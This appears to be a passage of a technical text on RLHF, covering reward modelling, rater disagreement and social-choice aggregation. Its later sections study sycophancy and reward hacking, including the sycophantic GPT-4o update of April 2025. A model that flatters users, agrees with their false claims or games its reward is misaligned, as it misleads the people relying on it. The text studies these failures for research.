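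Other theoretical work identifies two more weaknesses of DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that offline methods need data covering the responses of every policy they might reach, while online methods need to cover only the best policy's responses. If no comparison includes a bear story with a sad ending, DPO has no direct evidence about sad endings, but an online policy may write one and get a score for it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when policies can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, training with an accurate reward model still finds the best policy available, while DPO may not, even with fresh responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the better approach depends on the data and on what the models can represent. DPO remains attractive to a developer with a good set of comparisons and little computing power.

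### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI's raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Part of this gain came from supervised fine-tuning. But raters also preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time to the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the reward helped.

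On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed instructions in languages and tasks that were rare in its training data. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

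The same training made the model worse at other tasks. Its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer models without the training.

Their remedy was to mix in some of GPT-3's original training. Alongside the penalized score, the policy also had to keep giving high probability to ordinary text:

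objective = average penalized score + γ × average log-probability of the original training text

The coefficient γ sets the weight of this second goal. The mixture reduced the losses on every test without making raters like the responses less. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on SQuAD, DROP and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the results on SQuAD and DROP. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to directly restrain the model's behavior elsewhere.

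Newer models can still lose abilities in this way. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama only on the reward model's scores for ordinary chatbot requests, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. Training on both chatbot requests and mathematics problems brought accuracy to 57.3 percent and gave a slightly better AlpacaEval result than chatbot requests alone. Training on mathematics first and then on chatbot requests gave a MATH500 accuracy of 33.3 percent, while the reverse order gave 54.7 percent.

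### Less variety

Raising the probability of high-scoring responses lowers the probability of the others, so the model's output becomes less varied. In the three-response example, two responses drawn from the reference model are the same 38 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent at the optimum for β = 0.5. This loss of variety comes from the objective, so a more accurate reward model or a better algorithm would not remove it.

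Lanchantin and colleagues tracked variety by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the mathematics experiment, entropy fell sharply with both GRPO and the versions of DPO that used fresh responses. It fell less when a reward model scored open-ended requests, perhaps because those scores have many levels, while the mathematics reward had only two, for right and wrong answers. Adding an entropy reward to the objective did not reliably keep entropy stable.

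Losing variety affects whose preferences the policy serves. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a cheerful bear story and 40 percent a sad one, the reward model has learned this exactly, and the reference model writes both equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the cheerful story 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the share rises to 98 percent. With no KL penalty, the policy would write only the cheerful story, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls preference collapse.

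## When raters disagree

When 60 percent of raters choose a cheerful bear story and 40 percent a sad one, the data doesn't show why they disagreed. Some of the 40 percent may have misread a story. Others may have taken "better" to mean closer to the prompt, or may like sad endings. Some may have had no preference but clicked on a story because the task required an answer. A reward model learns from all of these choices in the same way, although each cause would need a different correction.

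### How often people agree with each other and with themselves

InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. Researchers often measure agreement differently for newer datasets. On one such scale, HelpSteer2's raw preferences reached 0.49 out of 1 in 2025. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Their ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm cases.

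Raters also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. Ten returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had called it "slightly better". Some changes may have been small, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change.

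With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way even if they were independent, and it is wider because they came from only ten people. But the result affects how to interpret agreement between raters. If a person picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time, they will match their own earlier choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes and the same unreliability would also agree 68 percent of the time. So an agreement rate of 73 percent doesn't by itself show that raters want different things. To find out whether they do, a developer has to ask some of them the same question twice.

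### Telling the causes apart

Careless mistakes are the simplest cause of disagreement. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people from many countries scored replies from language models, one person gave the same reply a score of 47 and later a 1. The reply only repeated the user's words, so the person probably hadn't read it properly the first time.

Unclear criteria are harder to detect, because a rater can apply a private interpretation consistently and give the same answer when the question is repeated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. The developer has to interview raters or compare how different groups use the term, and then rewrite the instructions.

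Some disagreements would remain even with perfect instructions and more careful raters. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. Either answer can be reasonable, depending on which history the reader has in mind. The paper also cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 percent supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48 percent supported equal treatment across race and religion.

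PRISM is larger and more international, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that people's preferences about language models are subjective and depend on context. A developer's choice of raters therefore matters, even if every rater is careful.

Chua and colleagues then asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to locally relevant prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. They take this as evidence that choosing a single winner discards answers that people consider valid. However, participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce at least two majority-accepted responses for about 80 percent of prompts. The result therefore shows that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice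 would hide, but it isn't evidence that they share particular cultural views. A reward model also gives the runner-up a lower score rather than discarding it, and how rarely the policy then writes it depends on the KL penalty.

### Choices without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers work out how to combine raters' answers, they should establish whether those answers express preferences at all. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. This suggests that they had no stable opinion to report. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

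The researchers looked for this in PRISM by finding people who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases. In one, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, four confusion or inattention, and one a genuine but unsettled view. These cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. PRISM participants were also scoring replies within whole conversations, so other parts of the conversation may have affected their scores.

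The PluriHarms data included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers acknowledge that someone could regard any difference in wording as meaningful.

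According to the paper's summary, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results support a smaller shift in the mean. The researchers divided the raters at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

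To reach each verdict, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority's judgment, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6 percent roughly matches the sum of the two, although a developer would apply only the first filter. Verdicts were also unusually easy to change because the researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64 percent at the three middle levels of harm.

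The measure of inconsistency has another problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives every prompt about child harm a high rating will look consistent, while someone who separates mild prompts from serious ones may look inconsistent. This could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. A developer who used this measure to filter raters might give more weight to people who react to the subject of a prompt and less to those who react to its details.

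Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments are stable, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. They say nobody has yet established whether filtering or reweighting raters this way improves a reward model. They recommend starting with a cheap check that shows raters 5 to 8 percent of items twice. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The check can find raters who answer almost at random, but it can't distinguish those who have no preference from those who construct one on the spot.

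### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose every rater is careful and has settled preferences. Raters compare three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C. From best to worst, 55 percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B the highest score. If A's score is set to 0, B's is 0.53 and C's is −0.99.

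| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the direction of the first comparison wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising that response's score would reduce the loss. B wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons, A wins 55 percent and C wins 22.5 percent, so B gets the highest score, followed by A and then C.

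Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses this way whenever the data leaves out something that affects raters' choices, which they call *hidden context*. This can be the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. For example, Anthropic's early public dataset combined comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness.

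Policy training then increases B's lead, as it did for the cheerful bear story. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes B more than 99 percent of the time, even though most raters prefer A.

Some people would still defend B, because every rater puts it first or second, while 45 percent put A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower, stronger support. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness, since a distinctive story that half of readers love and half hate will tend to lose to one that nobody minds.

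B wins only because the comparisons include C, which no rater ranks first, and this is harder to defend. If raters compared only A and B, A would score higher. If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently, B comes first only when C makes up more than a tenth of the draws. As Halpern and colleagues note, a language model often writes many versions of one answer, so the number of paraphrases of C in the dataset could determine whether A or B scores higher.

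Developers can also change the winner before training begins by replacing the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many do this. In this example, A then wins both of its pairings and comes first. This amounts to another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The same preferences thus lead to different rewards depending on whether developers take this step, which might look like routine data cleaning.

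Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count may give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 45 percent, C's would rise to 50 percent and A would win with 55 percent. That would take coordination, and the researchers don't claim to have observed it.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose three possible answers have the following benefits, on a scale that is somehow the same for everyone:

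| Answer | Benefit to high-income users (80%) | Benefit to low-income users (20%) | Average win rate | Average benefit | Benefit to worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 10 | 0 | 80% | 8.0 | 0 |
| One-line mention | 9 | 5 | 50% | 8.2 | 5 |
| Detailed guide | 6 | 8 | 20% | 6.4 | 6 |

A Bradley–Terry model ranks no mention highest, one line has the highest average benefit, and a rule that helps the worse-off group selects the detailed guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that regression on ratings would recover the average benefit even with hidden context. But this works only if raters score benefit on a common scale, and someone still has to decide that the average is the right goal.

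*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should treat such decisions as problems of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The paper applies this to who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how developers combine it. Developers can't use social choice theory to determine which rule is morally right, but they can use it to work out what each rule does when a group is divided. They can then choose a rule deliberately instead of getting the Borda count by default from a training loss.

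### Distributions instead of single scores

One way to preserve disagreement is to train on the proportion of raters who chose each response instead of the majority's choice. But with a standard reward model, this only narrows the gap between the two responses' scores. A 55–45 split becomes a gap of 0.20, whether raters were nearly indifferent or strongly divided.

Distributional reward models predict a range of possible scores for each response. The Gaussian version gives each response a mean score and a variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by ten doesn't change any of the predicted choices. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish a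 large difference in mean scores with wide disagreement from a small difference with narrow disagreement.

Their solution is to add two rough labels to each response, which record whether it exceeds a low standard and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the standards are 0 and 2. If a response has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the low standard and a 50 percent chance of exceeding the high one, its mean must be 2 and its standard deviation about 2. If the chances are 98 and 50 percent, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is about 1. A single score would treat the two responses as equal, although the first is more likely to be very good or very bad.

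Fang and colleagues report that this improved both reward models and the policies trained with them on four datasets with divided preferences. But their rough labels came from other reward models or language model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those systems instead of people. Variance also doesn't show why raters disagree, since carelessness and opposed values can both increase it.

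Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional models on Anthropic's combined data. The models detected that the data mixed two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and their scores were more uncertain where the two conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by setting these goals against each other. When the researchers penalized responses with uncertain scores, the reward model gave jailbroken responses the higher score much less often.

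A developer who models the full distribution of ratings still has to decide whose preferences should win. If the developer trains on the mean, enthusiastic supporters of a response can outweigh its opponents. Penalizing variance gives opponents more influence. That makes sense when a response explains how to build a weapon, but when the request is for a satirical poem, the same penalty would steer the policy towards inoffensive ones.

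### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Robust losses assume that some recorded choices are the reverse of what the rater really preferred. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a flipping probability ε to the training loss. If p is the probability that the rater truly prefers a response, the probability that the data records it as preferred is:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

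With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.74, so the loss can treat some contrary labels as errors and still fit a strong preference. At ε = 0.5, a label carries no information and has no effect on training. Above 0.5, training moves the policy against the label. Earlier methods used one flipping rate for the whole dataset, but Xu and colleagues estimate it for each comparison from features such as response length, because they expect longer responses to cause more mistakes.

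They tested their method, FA-DPO, by reversing some labels in existing datasets. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the policy ranks correctly. Win rate is how often a language model judge preferred the policy's responses to those of the supervised fine-tuned model, with ties counting as half.

| Reversed labels | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
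|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO kept its accuracy when ordinary DPO's fell almost to chance. The win rates are less clear, since DPO did better with 40 percent of labels reversed than with 20 percent. On the original data, FA-DPO ranked test pairs more accurately but did not write better responses. The experiment also favoured the method, because the artificial errors depended on the kinds of features FA-DPO was designed to use. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so the experiment tested the recovery of altered labels and involved no disagreement between people.

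Using a robust loss means assuming that each comparison has one correct answer, which is a value judgment. The assumption is reasonable when a rater has clicked the wrong button. But suppose 55 percent of raters prefer A to B because of their values. With an assumed error rate of ε = 0.45, the loss can fit this split perfectly by treating A as everyone's preference and 45 percent of the labels as mistakes. The comparisons alone can't rule out this explanation, so a developer needs repeated judgments or raters' explanations before treating a minority as noise.

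### Rewards for groups and for individuals

Other methods keep track of who made each choice. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, represents different groups' preferences separately and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the Pell Grant example, this rule selects the detailed guide. Compared with the one-line mention, the guide raises the lowest benefit by one point but lowers high-income users' benefit by three. The rule protects a minority whose needs the average would hide, but it can impose a large loss on most people for a small gain to the worst-off group. The developer also has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide.

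Someone must also decide what counts as a group, and the PluriHarms results suggest that demographic categories are a poor guide. Raters who had encountered more toxic content online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But Li and colleagues' demographic and psychological measures explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 percent when they included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent. The researchers point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, a reward model for, say, educated women would miss most of the disagreement within that group.

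A personal reward model avoids the problem of disagreement between raters by predicting what one user would choose. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of how those raters judged harm, though much of the variation in their judgments remained unexplained.

Giving a model information about a user doesn't always produce answers the user likes. In the memory study, language models answered each question twice, once with access to personal details and once without. When the models were told to use these details where appropriate, users preferred the personalized answer 38.7 percent of the time and the other answer 41.9 percent. When the instructions encouraged more personalization, those figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent.

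The researchers then trained a reward model that used the user's personal details. It predicted choices with 72.8 percent accuracy, against an average of 58.8 percent for existing reward models. They tested it on people whose choices it had not trained on, so it had mostly learned general rules about when personal details are welcome. They also used only the 291 comparisons in which users strongly preferred one answer, because weaker preferences had often changed when the comparisons were repeated. The result therefore leaves out close choices, where people's tastes might differ most subtly.

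Personal reward models give each user authority over the answers they receive. This works when other people have little stake in the outcome, as in a choice between a cheerful and a sad bear story, but not when a user asks for help disabling a reactor's safety systems. The user might score a complete answer very highly, and their reward model would contain no judgments from the people living near the reactor, who also have a claim to be heard.

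## When raters prefer the wrong answer

The remedies for disagreement depend on several answers being acceptable, or on careless choices averaging out. Neither condition holds when most raters make the same mistake. Adding raters makes a majority vote more reliable only if most raters prefer the right answer. Suppose an answer to a medical question contains a subtle error, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to the accurate answer because it reads better. If they judge independently, a majority vote among five raters picks the wrong answer 68 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it about 98 percent of the time.

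When raters prefer a wrong answer, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately also reproduces their error more faithfully, because it has to give the wrong answer the higher score. Held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem if they come from raters who make the same mistake, and a reward model that scored the accurate answer higher would do worse on them.

### What raters can't check

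Raters can reward only what they notice. They can see whether a poem rhymes, but in a few minutes they often can't tell whether a long program works or a statistic is real, so they have to rely on signs of quality such as detail, a confident tone or agreement with what they already believe. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on an imperfect reward learns to look good under evaluation without achieving what its developers wanted.

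This doesn't mean that training on approval always makes answers worse. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, and raters approve the convincing ones:

| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 |

Of the 100 answers, raters approve 50 and catch 30 of the 40 that are wrong. If training then makes the policy write only answers like those in the "convincing" column, 80 percent will be correct instead of 60 percent, but raters will catch none of the errors. If convincing answers were no more likely to be correct than unconvincing ones, approval would still rise to 100 percent, with no gain in accuracy.

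### Length

Length is an easily visible sign of quality, but a longer answer may look more thorough without containing more information. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions and answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies.

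The researchers sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens by length and compared the average reward score before and after training within each band. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift to longer answers. They also trained policies with no reward model at all, using a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer received a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer received 1, regardless of content. The table shows win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model.

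| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is probably too low, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. The share was 15 percent with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

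The win rates came from language models simulating human judges, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. Keeping the longest of every eight WebGPT answers from the fine-tuned model gave an average length of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48 percent. The policy trained on length alone won 56 percent of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptively to produce longer answers. Training with the learned reward models therefore seems to have added little that a length target couldn't, but some of the extra length was useful.

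Simple corrections reduced the bias but had drawbacks. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty cut the average answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but the policy won only 45 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Rescaling the rewards cut the average to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49 percent, close to a tie. Penalizing length directly stopped the policy from learning on two of the three datasets. No correction to PPO worked on all three datasets, and answers always ended up longer than before training.

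Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones brought the correlation to −0.13, but reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. Some loss was inevitable because the raters behind the held-out comparisons also slightly preferred longer answers. Another change to the reward model's training lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35, with accuracy at 62.5 percent.

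A later generation of Skywork's reward models scored much higher on RM-Bench than an earlier one, which suggests that reward models can learn to rely less on style. However, the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

### Sycophancy in human comparisons

Sycophancy is harder to correct, because agreeing with a user is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how common it was in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant went along with the mistake even though it could name the real poet. When the researchers replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of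 questions.

The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's early public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

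With other features held equal, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, so what a policy learns depends on what happens when truthfulness conflicts with matching the user's beliefs.

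Sharma and colleagues tested such conflicts with prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. They compared a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with the user with two kinds of truthful response, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

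Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair, which set a sycophantic response against a correction with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false belief, so they had no need to defend it. The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore tested raters on responses that a very capable sycophantic model might produce, which is harder than ordinary rating.

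*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response validated it. In a check on 299 examples, its judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92 percent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more validating response was preferred than the less validating one.

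| Dataset | Who compared the responses | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two responses were most often equally validating. Raters did not favour agreement everywhere, and much of their preference for it was justified. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement can cause trouble, because if most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

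The large figure for Chatbot Arena matters because its users vote on responses to their own prompts. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks who was right has an interest in the answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when they come from people judging responses to their own prompts than from independent raters, because people share the misconceptions in the prompts they write. The table is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it, since the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions.

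### How training amplifies a slight preference

Policy training amplifies a slight preference for agreement, as it did for the cheerful bear story. Suppose 30 percent of the reference model's answers agree with a user's false claim and the rest correct it. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time when comparing the two, so the reward model scores it 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and the policy agrees 76 percent of the time.

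The effect also depends on the reference model. If it agrees only 1 percent of the time, the same reward raises this to 7 percent. A model that already gives high probability to factually correct answers produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for answers with different scores. Training increases agreement with a false claim exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. With a strong KL penalty, this amounts to comparing the two average scores, but with a weak one, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. Training makes the policy agree less often at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the policy almost always agrees, because it has learned to write the persuasive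 answers.

To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. A language model then wrote 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. This explains why Sharma and colleagues had found that some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's training while best-of-n reduced others.

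Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 brings the policy back to agreeing 30 percent of the time. The corrected policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the reference model does.

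The correction needs a detector for agreement and someone who knows which claims are false. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training, for example by agreeing through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction, placing a request for truthful answers at the start of every conversation the reward model scored. Best-of-n then selected fewer sycophantic responses, but still far more than it did with a reward that always favoured the truth.

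### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters were the main source of sycophancy, it should appear mostly after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They used three tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, another how often it adopts the user's opinions, and the third how far it protects the user's self-image. These are the average rates over the three models:

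| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Adopting the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the rise on the second and third tests came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Changing only the preference comparisons would therefore leave much of these models' sycophancy in place.

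The result is weaker evidence about RLHF itself. The three models learned preferences through DPO or a related method, not reinforcement learning against a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of earlier preference training, because its example responses often come from existing models. How much sycophancy preference training adds also depends on the comparisons, as the differences between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggest. Yang and colleagues show that preference training needn't add much, but a developer who adds a biased reward can still make a model much worse.

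### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

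The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't attribute the whole episode to the ratings.

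Changing the weights of the reward signals can make the total reward favor flattery even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs-up/down signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. When the thumbs signal has 30 percent of the weight and the main reward has the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.06. At 45 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

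OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but this trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it again measured approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

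By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a second post, on May 2, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to offer some updates to volunteers first. The posts contain no evidence of how well these planned changes worked.

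### Errors that become harder to spot

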